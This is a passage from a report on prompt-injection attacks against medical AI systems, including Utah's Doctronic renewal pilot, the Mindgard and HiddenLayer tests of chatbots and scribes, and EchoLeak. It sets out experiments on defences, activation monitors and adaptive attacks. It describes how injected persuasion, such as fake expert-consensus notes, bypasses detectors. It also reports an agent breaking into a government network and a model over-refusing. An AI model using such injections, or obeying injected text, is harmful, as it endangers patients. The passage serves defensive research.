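In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The letter does not mention security or Mindgard's test.

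The state replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. The state's strongest argument was that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The response also lists the limits on drugs and treatment changes, the clinical questions that the AI must ask, and the rules for referring difficult cases to a physician.

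The state said it could change or cancel the pilot if the results fell short, and denied any financial interest in the outcome. It invited the board to review the data and assess future proposals. It also criticised how the board had acted, saying such letters should come out of public meetings. The reply doesn't mention the chatbot test, which the board had not raised.

The reply addresses the board's immediate safety concern better than its longer-term one. Requiring physicians to approve every renewal is a substantial safeguard, but the agreement ends this requirement in the second phase. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from July, said Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

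### Unsafe text and unsafe action

Mindgard showed that Doctronic's public chatbot could produce unsafe text, but not that any Doctronic service would take an unsafe action. The pilot seems to prevent unsafe text about OxyContin from leading to an unsafe action, because the drug isn't on the approved list and the service cannot increase a dose. If ordinary software enforces these rules outside the model, nothing the model writes about OxyContin will send an order to a pharmacy.

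These barriers offer less protection for drugs on the list. The decision to renew depends partly on what patients say about symptoms, side effects and new diagnoses, which neither the list nor a dispensing record can confirm. An injection could, in principle, lead the AI to renew a drug that the patient should stop taking, but a patient could get the same result more easily by lying. Injection adds much to the risk only if it prevents a referral to a physician that a lie would not prevent, or if it comes from someone other than the patient.

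Pavelle told MedCity News that there probably isn't a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. This is a fair point about motive, but some drugs on the original list are much more dangerous. These include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) proposed taking flecainide off the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and a physician visit after about 90 days. A dishonest patient or a successful injection could get around the questions. The laboratory results are a stronger check because nothing written in a chat can produce them.

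The memorandum also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to have a free video visit or let it retrieve their health records, though patients could decline both. A fuller record would help the AI check what patients tell it, but it would also bring in discharge summaries and specialists' notes, opening a route for indirect injection that the pilot otherwise largely avoids. The memorandum weighs clinical benefit against access to care but does not discuss this injection risk.

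Text in a note for a physician is a harder case, because the physician can do things that the AI can't. Doctronic reported in its proposal to the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. A physician who knows that figure might not read each note very critically. Under the pilot agreement, however, reviewers are to assess how accurately the AI took the patient's history. They can do this properly only by reading the conversation itself, where an injection would probably be easier to spot.

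The agreement also excludes Doctronic's other services, so the state's assurances about the pilot don't cover the public chatbot that Mindgard tested. Unsafe advice from a public chatbot can do harm if a user follows it. Mindgard's testers knew the advice was false because they had caused it. A user would have no such warning if a third party had altered the message on its way to the model, as in the experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues.

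The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right. It also notes that agreement with clinicians in an ordinary evaluation is weak evidence of how a system handles hostile input. An authorised red-team test of the pilot itself would be much better evidence than Mindgard's findings or Pavelle's description.

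### Results from the pilot

Utah's early results are encouraging but don't measure security. The state's status report said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated disagreements between its AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI was generally too cautious. The slides also mention an independent evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's data, but they don't mention any test of the system under attack.

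Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, or at most about a quarter. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Even 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about one in 200, at the 95% confidence level. They would also provide almost no evidence about injection unless some of the patients had tried it.

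Responsibility for any harm was unclear at first. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state found in a memorandum that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. Its slides later listed changes to the terms to clarify liability.

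In October 2026, Utah approved three more medical AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). A draft law published on November 24 would tighten the definition of review by requiring a clinician to assess each output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to judge it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

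Neither checking a sample nor checking afterwards would count as meaningful review under the draft, so only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot would meet the definition. The later phases could still go ahead under a special agreement with the state, but the state could not describe them as having meaningful review.

### Reports on ambient scribes

In *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Green describes a test by the security company Mindgard in which Heidi, an Australian ambient scribe, gave diagnoses and dangerous instructions that its rules should have prevented. Health New Zealand said that 1,250 doctors and other frontline staff were using Heidi in emergency departments.

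Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, called Mindgard's account an overclaim. Welsh said that a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the result, and that Heidi had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard made contact. Health New Zealand called the problem minor and said it was confined to one test session and posed no risk to patient information. Australian media reported that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing the product.

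The Heidi test shows that the scribe's instructions did not reliably confine it to writing notes. Because the tester acted as the clinician using the scribe, the test doesn't show that a patient's speech or an imported letter could also make it do other tasks.

HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) deals more directly with incoming records. The company says its researchers found in autumn 2025 that an imported document could manipulate a widely used scribe and expose confidential data from the systems behind it. It says the scribe documented visits for more than two million patients a week.

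HiddenLayer doesn't name the product, so readers cannot ask the maker to confirm or dispute the account. HiddenLayer also sells protection against this kind of attack. Despite the word "breach" in the title, the report describes what an attacker could have done and doesn't identify anyone who did it. The account gives hospitals good reason to question their suppliers, but it is weak evidence about scribes in general.

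### EchoLeak, a parallel outside medicine

The nearest well-documented parallel is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office software assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025. An email from an outsider could cause Copilot to reveal information from inside the organisation, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

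The resemblance to a referral letter is close, because in both cases an outsider's text reaches a model that can also read private information.

The comparison with EchoLeak is weaker for clinical harm. EchoLeak involved data disclosure, whereas the main danger in summarization or triage is that someone will believe a false statement. Microsoft could also fix the flaw by closing the path through which data left the system. A hospital cannot block a false diagnosis in the same way, because the summary has to reach the clinician to be useful.

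### What incident databases record

An entry in an incident database does not necessarily mean that something happened to a patient. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. A January 2026 entry, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, classifies its subject as an "AI Incident" and lists physical injury as the type of harm and women among those affected.

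The entry in the OECD's monitor is about the experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues, which used simulated patients, so no pregnant woman received thalidomide. An AI system wrote the explanation for the entry's label, in which it described the harm as "not hypothetical but demonstrated through experimental attacks". This mistakes evidence that a model can give dangerous advice for evidence that the advice hurt someone. The OECD states that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

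The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, holds a news report on the same study, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The report says that the patients were virtual, but it wrongly says that the unsafe advice persisted in more than 80% of cases for all three models. Claude 3 Haiku repeated it in fewer than half. Anyone counting entries across the two databases could mistake one laboratory study for two incidents involving patients.

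These two entries don't show whether a confirmed case exists elsewhere in the databases or in regulators' files. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts have raised the possibility of an outsider taking over a hospital's agent through injected text. The article also covers two real events but attributes neither to injection. In one, an automated meeting assistant recorded Ontario physicians discussing seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people. In the other, an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network.

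### Why an injection could go unrecorded

A successful injection can look like an ordinary mistake, so a clinician who spots a wrong dose in a summary may correct it without investigating. To find the cause, someone would have to keep the exact text the model received, including anything invisible on screen, and compare the output with and without the suspicious passage. A busy clinic has little reason to do this for an error it has already fixed.

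The meeting assistant in Ontario sent its summary to people who should not have received it, so they could notice the mistake. If a summary leaves out a symptom, nobody has a similar sign that something went wrong. The person who wrote the injected text might know about the omission but would probably not report it.

Hospitals may also not know that staff are using a tool, in which case they can't investigate it properly. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which sells digital security, so it may not be representative.

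Even a formal reporting system can miss cases. Doctronic must tell Utah about complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who gets sick weeks later may see another doctor who knows nothing about the renewal. The monthly sample in the third phase would help only a little. If ten renewals in a month involved a successful injection, a random check of 5–10% of renewals would have about a 40–65% chance of including at least one of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

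Reports from outsiders can get lost too, as Mindgard's closed support tickets suggest. Both databases' entries on the Korean study also draw on news coverage, and a university study with a striking result is more likely to get that coverage than a hospital's quiet correction of a patient's record.

None of this is evidence that injections are happening. Suppose hospitals had a 1% chance of detecting and publishing each case, independently of the others. If 100 cases had occurred, there would be about a 37% chance that none had become public. A lack of published cases would therefore do little to rule out a modest number of hidden ones. It would also give no reason to believe in them, since there would be no published cases if none had occurred.

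## Experiments on defences: warnings, filters, trained models and checks

A successful injection may go unnoticed, so hospitals have good reason to stop it before it changes an output. Developers can warn the model about untrusted text, screen that text with a detector, remove suspicious passages, or train the model to ignore injected instructions. On clinical text, these methods stop many injected commands but are much less effective against persuasion. Of two newer methods, one checks the conclusions in a record against the patient's findings, and the other checks the model's internal activity for signs of manipulation. Both did well in early experiments but have weaknesses that matter for patient care.

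### Seven defences on the same exam questions

Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences with the 591 exam questions and eight injected passages that they had used to compare single models with teams. Three defences change only the prompt. The first adds a warning that the record may contain text meant to change the model's instructions. The second adds delimiters where the record starts and ends, so that the model can treat everything between them as data. The third, the "sandwich" method, repeats the task after the record.

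PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel detect injections. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores how likely a text is to contain one. DataSentinel gives a specially trained model the suspicious text along with a simple task that has a known answer, and flags the text if the model fails the task. In this experiment, the system gave no answer when a record was flagged. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected text and then removes it, so the system can still answer from the rest of the record.

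Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore instructions in the part of the input that holds untrusted text.

The table gives the attack success rate for each defence. The last row is Sakib and colleagues' own method.

| Defence | Single Qwen | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | Single Llama | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
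| Warning | 20.1% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Sandwich | 23.6% | 25.7% | 19.5% | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | 30.3% | 27.8% | 18.4% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.7% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 48.9% | 54.7% |
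| Check against findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

The warning reduced attack success by 30% to 47% in the Qwen systems but had almost no effect for Llama. Delimiters made four of the five systems slightly worse. With the single Qwen model, they raised the success rate of a note citing an invented study from 19.6% to 29.1%.

PromptGuard 2 stopped every injected order but did not change attack success for the six persuasive passages in any of the five systems. Its improvement in the table therefore comes entirely from stopping orders, and Llama benefited most because it had followed nearly all of them without a defence.

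PromptArmor did better, cutting the average success of orders from 98% to 2% and of persuasion from 48% to 31% for MDAgents with Llama. However, it flagged none of the injected texts from *MedMisBench* or MPIB, which persuade rather than instruct. The hardest passage to stop was a note that attributed a wrong answer to expert consensus. Even with the existing defence that worked best against it, the note succeeded in 31% of cases in MDAgents with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

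Injected orders worked less often on Meta-SecAlign than on ordinary Llama (74% against 99% for the single model), but injected persuasion worked slightly more often (40% against 37%). Accuracy on questions without injected text also fell, from 83.2% to 76.5% for the single model and from 81.4% to 61.9% for MDAgents. A hospital using Meta-SecAlign in a team like MDAgents would have lost much accuracy for little added security.

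### Five configurations in the medical benchmark

Lee and colleagues tested their 13 open models on MPIB in five configurations. One had no defence, and another had a hardened system prompt that told the model to prioritise its operator's instructions over retrieved text. The other three used a small language model to clean the input. An input guard rewrote the user's message, a context sanitizer rewrote the retrieved documents, and a combined version did both.

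The table shows the high-severity harm rates for two of the models, and how often each wrongly refused an ordinary medical question.

| Defence | Qwen-2.5-72B, direct harm | Qwen-2.5-72B, indirect harm | Qwen-2.5-72B, wrongful refusals | Meditron-70B, direct harm | Meditron-70B, indirect harm | Meditron-70B, wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 53.1% | 16.0% |
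| Hardened prompt | 67.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 98.5% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| Input guard | 50.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 89.6% | 45.3% | 17.0% |
| Context sanitizer | 65.7% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 94.0% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| Combined | 56.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 37.5% | 33.6% |

The input guard lowered the high-severity harm rate for direct injection in all 13 models, but never below 50.7%. In the July 2026 check on newer models, it lowered the rate from 62.7% to 50.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 70.1% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hardened prompt was less reliable and raised the rate in six of the 13 models.

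The combined defence gave Meditron-70B its lowest rate of successful indirect injections, but it also doubled the share of ordinary questions the model wrongly refused, to about a third. Clinicians would probably stop using a tool that refused so often.

A defence can also cause harm directly. Lee and colleagues examined 56 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a defence than without one. In 14 of them, the answer had been safe until the input guard rewrote the question. The guard had removed clinical details but left the injection, so the model had less clinical information to counter it. In the other 42, the defences made the model refuse questions it should have answered.

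Some of the benchmark's largest changes may have occurred because the defences affected how often the automated judge returned a valid score, rather than how often the models gave dangerous advice. Answers without a valid score count as harmful by default. The context sanitizer appeared to raise the indirect harm rate of MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, from 64.1% to 75.0% (from 41 to 48 of 64 answers), but the published figures imply that 27 of the original 41 were unscored. The combined defence appeared to lower MedGemma-27B's rate from 26.6% to 9.4%, but 15 of the 17 answers counted as harmful without a defence also seem to have been unscored.

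Lee and colleagues describe these defences as diagnostic tools, not protection for a working system. Sakib and colleagues tested the hardened prompt and the context sanitizer on newer models and got similarly weak results. Neither defence changed the share of harmful answers by more than five percentage points, and in some systems the share rose.

### How detectors perform on unfamiliar text

Detectors are the easiest defence to add because they don't require changing the model, but their published scores can be very misleading. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on BIPIA (an older collection of injected emails, tables and code) and on the data that two simulated agents receive from their tools, but used no clinical text.

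Liu set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless text and measured how many injections it caught. PIGuard, whose training data included more than a thousand full examples from BIPIA, caught 95.1% on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle tasks such as email and banking. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style data, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% in the other agent test, but 37.7% on BIPIA. Training on text similar in form to the test text seemed to matter more than training on the same attacks.

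At their default settings, the detectors flagged from none to more than 90% of the harmless tool data. A detector's performance on ordinary writing did not predict these rates. One flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo data and 66.9% in the other agent test.

A hospital therefore has to test a detector on its own messages, letters and records. Clinical writing may be particularly hard to classify because it contains so many instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence wrongly flagged or filtered 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, mostly because they contained instruction-like language.

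In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, neither PromptGuard 2 nor DataSentinel lowered accuracy on exam questions without injected text, so neither seems to have blocked a question that the system would have got right. But the single Qwen model answered only about 537 questions correctly, and zero false alarms in 537 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would still mean many false alarms in a busy hospital.

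### Checking conclusions against findings

Sakib and colleagues based their own defence on their finding that a model that has followed an injected passage rejects it in 84% to 89% of cases when checking it against the patient's findings alone. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a similar result for web pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Models that act on a bad passage during another task can often recognise it when checking it is their only task.

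The defence runs after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a clinical judgment. Findings include symptoms, measurements and test results. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A larger model looks at whether any of the judgments supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
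3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software removes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what is left. If all the judgments pass, the first answer stands.

For the newborn exposed to HIV, the record also contained a true judgment that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. That judgment passed the check, while the injected note recommending reassurance failed. The system then recommended preventive medication again.

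Separating the sentences keeps the injected text from serving as evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped this step, the success rate of the expert-consensus note rose from 10% to between 33% and 40%. Because the method tests whether a conclusion follows from the findings, it also works on persuasive text that doesn't look like an attack.

Attack success fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on questions without injected text changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. With the medical model MedGemma, attack success in MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0%. The method was weaker on MPIB's free-text answers, where the share of at least moderately harmful answers fell from between 27% and 34% to between 12% and 20%, depending on the system.

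The check uses about 8,000 tokens per exam question, or about $2 per 1,000 records. Real records would cost more to check because the small model labels every sentence separately. A typical task in Duke's Scout tool uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, so checking a full chart this way could be slow as well as expensive.

The check's most serious weakness is that it can remove good advice. When the researchers added a true note supporting the correct answer to each question, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest questions from *MedMisBench*, the true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence lowered it to 52%.

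The checking model keeps only the judgments it can confirm, so it tends to reject correct advice on subjects where its knowledge is weak. A specialist's letter is most valuable in those cases. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources, which might reduce the loss of correct advice.

The method also depends on the findings being true. If someone changes a laboratory value, the check will accept conclusions that follow from the false value. The first step can also fail if the small model mistakes a judgment for a finding. However, the small model labelled injected text correctly in 97% of the records where the system followed an injection. Most failures came later, when the larger model accepted the injected conclusion.

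### Reading the model's internal activity

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for signs of injections in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token and change as the model processes the text. They used a published tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. Its developers trained it together with a second model, which was trained to rebuild the activations from the descriptions, so the descriptions have to retain information about the activations.

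For each case, the tool described the activations behind every token of the answer. A separate judge model read either those descriptions or the answer and decided whether someone had manipulated the system. The judge was not given the patient's letter, so an injection in the letter could not affect the judge directly.

In the main test, Gemma-3-27B had to summarize the important diagnoses in 50 real discharge letters from a research database. The injected text made it write vague, reassuring summaries that left the diagnoses out. The judge flagged 49 of the 50 cases (98%) from the internal descriptions, but only two (4%) from the summaries. It raised one false alarm on the 50 unaltered letters. When the injection was delivered a second way, the judge flagged 45 cases from the descriptions and one from the summaries.

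Two physicians also rated 234 of the model's answers from across the experiment and flagged almost none of the altered summaries. Like the judge, they had not seen the original letters, so their ratings don't show what a clinician would notice by comparing a summary with its source. The ratings better reflect what happens when a clinician reads only the summary.

The monitor failed in one condition. The researchers used injected text to make the model recommend a particular blood pressure drug while presenting this as neutral advice. The version that imitated a message from the system's operator was the most effective and the hardest to detect. The model recommended the drug in all 50 text cases, and the judge flagged only seven of these from the internal descriptions and none from the answers.

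With Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor again caught nearly all the omissions. In the drug condition where it had failed with Gemma, it flagged six of 50 injected cases and six of 50 clean ones, so it was no better than chance. A 12% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for routine use.

Hauke and colleagues did not test attackers trying to evade the monitor, and the judge's instructions described the kinds of manipulation used in the study. The translation tool's descriptions might also reflect information in the tool itself rather than what the monitored model represents. The method also needs access to the model's activations and a description for every token of the answer. A hospital that buys a model through a commercial service normally lacks this access, so the supplier would have to run the monitor.

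### False alarms when injections are rare

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when injections are rare. If a hospital receives 20,000 messages a day, and we assume that one in 100,000 contains an injection, it would receive an injected message about once every five days.

Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. Hauke and colleagues cite an earlier detector with this average false-alarm rate, which is low compared with many of those in Liu's tests. The calculation is:

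- False alarms = 20,000 × 0.5% = about 100 a day
- True alarms = 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 a day, if the detector catches every injection
- Share of alarms that are true = 0.2 ÷ 100.2 = about one in 500

At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend more than three hours a day checking alarms and find one injection every five days. They might also stop looking carefully long before one appeared.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common injections are. If 1 message in 1,000 contained an injection, about one alarm in six would be true. If 1 in 100 did, as in the study of résumés, about two in three would be.

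If one message in 100,000 contains an injection, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be true. To be reasonably confident of that rate, a hospital would have to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. The clinical experiments are far too small to show this. One false alarm in Hauke and colleagues' 50 clean letters is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a general benchmark for detectors, cites earlier work arguing that a very low false-alarm rate is a primary requirement because injections are rare.

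False alarms matter less if the detector sends flagged messages, without an AI summary, to the nurse who would have read them anyway. But this only works if few messages are flagged and the clinic still has enough staff to read them.

The same problem affects defences that change an answer without alerting anyone. On records without injected text, Sakib and colleagues' check turned about 0.2% of correct answers into wrong ones. If the same rate applied in a hospital that handles 20,000 messages a day and receives one injection every five days, the check could introduce up to 40 errors a day.

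For MDAgents with Qwen, the check prevented about 23 wrong answers for every 100 injected records that the system would otherwise have got right. On these figures, it would prevent more errors than it caused only if nearly 1% or more of records contained an injection. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a handful of exam questions. It also leaves out honest mistakes, such as a false diagnosis copied from an old note, which the check might catch and which are probably much more common than attacks. A hospital might reasonably adopt the check for that reason alone, but would first need to test it on real errors in real records.

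### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used fixed injected passages, although an attacker can revise a passage after it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attacks revised in this way, using automated search, other models and more than 500 human participants. The attacks broke all 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The developers had originally reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

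Several of these defences also appear in the medical comparison. Repeating the task after the untrusted text kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which may be the kind hospitals are most likely to get from patients.

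Other tests found smaller but substantial increases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The increase was smaller with a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

These rates usually count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, so the chance that a single attempt works can be much lower. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that in a public challenge to attack an email assistant, less than 1% of submissions achieved their full goal (0.81% in the first phase). At a rate of 0.81%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success.

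Sakib and colleagues also tested their check against attackers, using 100 exam questions. Some attackers knew how the defence worked and aimed at one of its steps, but could not see the system's answers. They succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. Another attacker did not know about the defence but saw each answer and could rewrite the text up to five times. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

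The check therefore still helped, but the range of 4% to 7% applies only to fixed text. Nobody appears to have tested the check against an attacker who knows the defence and can keep trying. The lower figures may be closer to the risk from a referral letter, because its sender usually doesn't see the result.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one defence that did hold, in which ordinary software checked each response before the user saw it. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. The software check let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

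Like the fix for EchoLeak, this is more encouraging for protecting confidential data than for preventing clinical errors. Software can search a response for a known secret, but it would need the correct diagnosis to detect a wrong one.

### Training a model on stronger attacks

The best recent result against adaptive attackers comes from a trained model. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who built DTap, set out to fix two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign was trained only on simple attacks, and the training method kept it too close to the original, vulnerable model.

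Both methods train on pairs of answers to an injected input. The good answer does the user's task and the bad one follows the injection. Training tries to increase this margin:

- Margin = [log p(good answer) − log p₀(good answer)] − [log p(bad answer) − log p₀(bad answer)]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer when the input contains the injection, and p₀ is the probability from the original model. Subtracting p₀ keeps training from changing the model so much that it can no longer do useful work.

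Meta-SecAlign and SecPO differ in the input given to the original model to calculate p₀. Meta-SecAlign uses the injected input. The original model often follows the injection, so training partly holds the new model to that bad behavior. SecPO uses a clean copy of the same input, so the new model learns to respond to an injected letter as the original would have responded to the letter without the injection. Using the clean copy also gives more weight to the examples in which the injection most affected the original model.

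For each of the harder training examples, another language model tried up to 240 times to find an effective injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran this search while training a small Llama model, then reused the results to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases against SecPO, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the original Qwen. DTap's fixed attacks, which covered 12 fields, succeeded 7.6%, 45.9% and 50.8% of the time, respectively. SecPO did about as well as the original model on ordinary tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, so it avoided the loss of accuracy that Sakib and colleagues found with Meta-SecAlign.

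DTap includes the simulated clinic, but Chen, Peng and colleagues did not publish a separate attack success rate for medical cases. They give one clinical example, in which injected text told the agent to produce a plausible but wrong diagnosis. SecPO correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, while Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis. In 481 cases drawn from all fields, the injection closely resembled the user's task. Attacks in these cases succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

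Hospitals could use a model like this only if their software labelled every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. Labelling an incoming referral letter is easy, but labelling a signed note that repeats something from the letter is much harder, because the note looks like the hospital's own work.

The labels also don't specify how the model should handle legitimate instructions in untrusted text. A summary of a discharge letter should report that the hospital wants a drug stopped, but the model writing the summary should not act on that instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained SecPO to disregard injected content, and say that getting a model to follow outside instructions only when they fit the user's request remains an open problem.

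Most importantly for medicine, SecPO's training used injected instructions, and Chen, Peng and colleagues list misleading information among the attacks that still need research. No published study appears to have tested SecPO on the persuasive passages that defeated the older defences, and Meta-SecAlign's results suggest that resistance to injected instructions may not extend to such passages.

Commercial models have also improved, though sometimes this makes them less useful for ordinary tasks. In another agent test, Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed only 70.0% of the ordinary tasks, partly because it refused too many, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They don't consider prompt injection solved, and they recommend combining trained models with detectors and limits on what the surrounding software can do.

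## System design and human review as safeguards

Some injected text will get past any filter or trained model, so hospitals also need safeguards that limit the damage when a model follows it. They can restrict what the model can read and do, constrain its output with ordinary software, and have people review the result. These measures protect well against data theft and unauthorised actions, but much less against false statements in a summary.

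### Access matched to the clinician

Under least privilege, software can use only the data and actions that its task requires. Khozam describes how a scribe could break this rule without any attack. A supplier sets up the tool with a general "clinician" role, and its summaries then include information that the clinician using it isn't allowed to see. An injection could exploit the same excess access to reach the wider record. Khozam wants each tool's permissions to match those of the individual clinician, and suppliers to demonstrate this before a hospital buys the tool.

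A tool should have no more permissions than the clinician using it, and fewer where possible, because a clinician's access can cover thousands of patients. A tool that summarizes one referral letter needs access to only one patient's record and doesn't need to send or change anything. For tools that change records, Goh and colleagues recommend that a human approve high-impact actions. Their example is a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes but cannot update the medication list until a clinician agrees.

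Narrow access requires someone to define permissions for every tool and keep them current as staff change roles. A tool may also miss an allergy or diagnosis in a part of the record it cannot open, so a summary should state which parts it covers.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that a model may obey any untrusted text it reads. They therefore propose that once an agent has read such text, the software should make it impossible for the text to trigger any harmful action. The table shows their six ways of doing this.

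| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead to the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the software combines the answers | Distort the answer about its own document |
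| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Survive in anything the model has already derived from the message |

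In a dual-model referral system, the quarantined model would read the letter and write a summary. The planning model would refer to that summary only by name, without seeing its text, and ordinary software would put the text in the clinician's inbox. An instruction in the letter to email the patient's record elsewhere would fail because the model that read it has no email tool. But a false diagnosis in the letter would pass into the summary and reach the clinician unchanged.

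The main drawback is reduced flexibility. An agent that must plan before reading a letter cannot order a different test because of what the letter says, although the ability to adapt in this way is often the reason for using an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications. A hospital that follows this advice will need several narrow tools instead of the one broad assistant a supplier might offer.

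### Fixed output formats and the medical example

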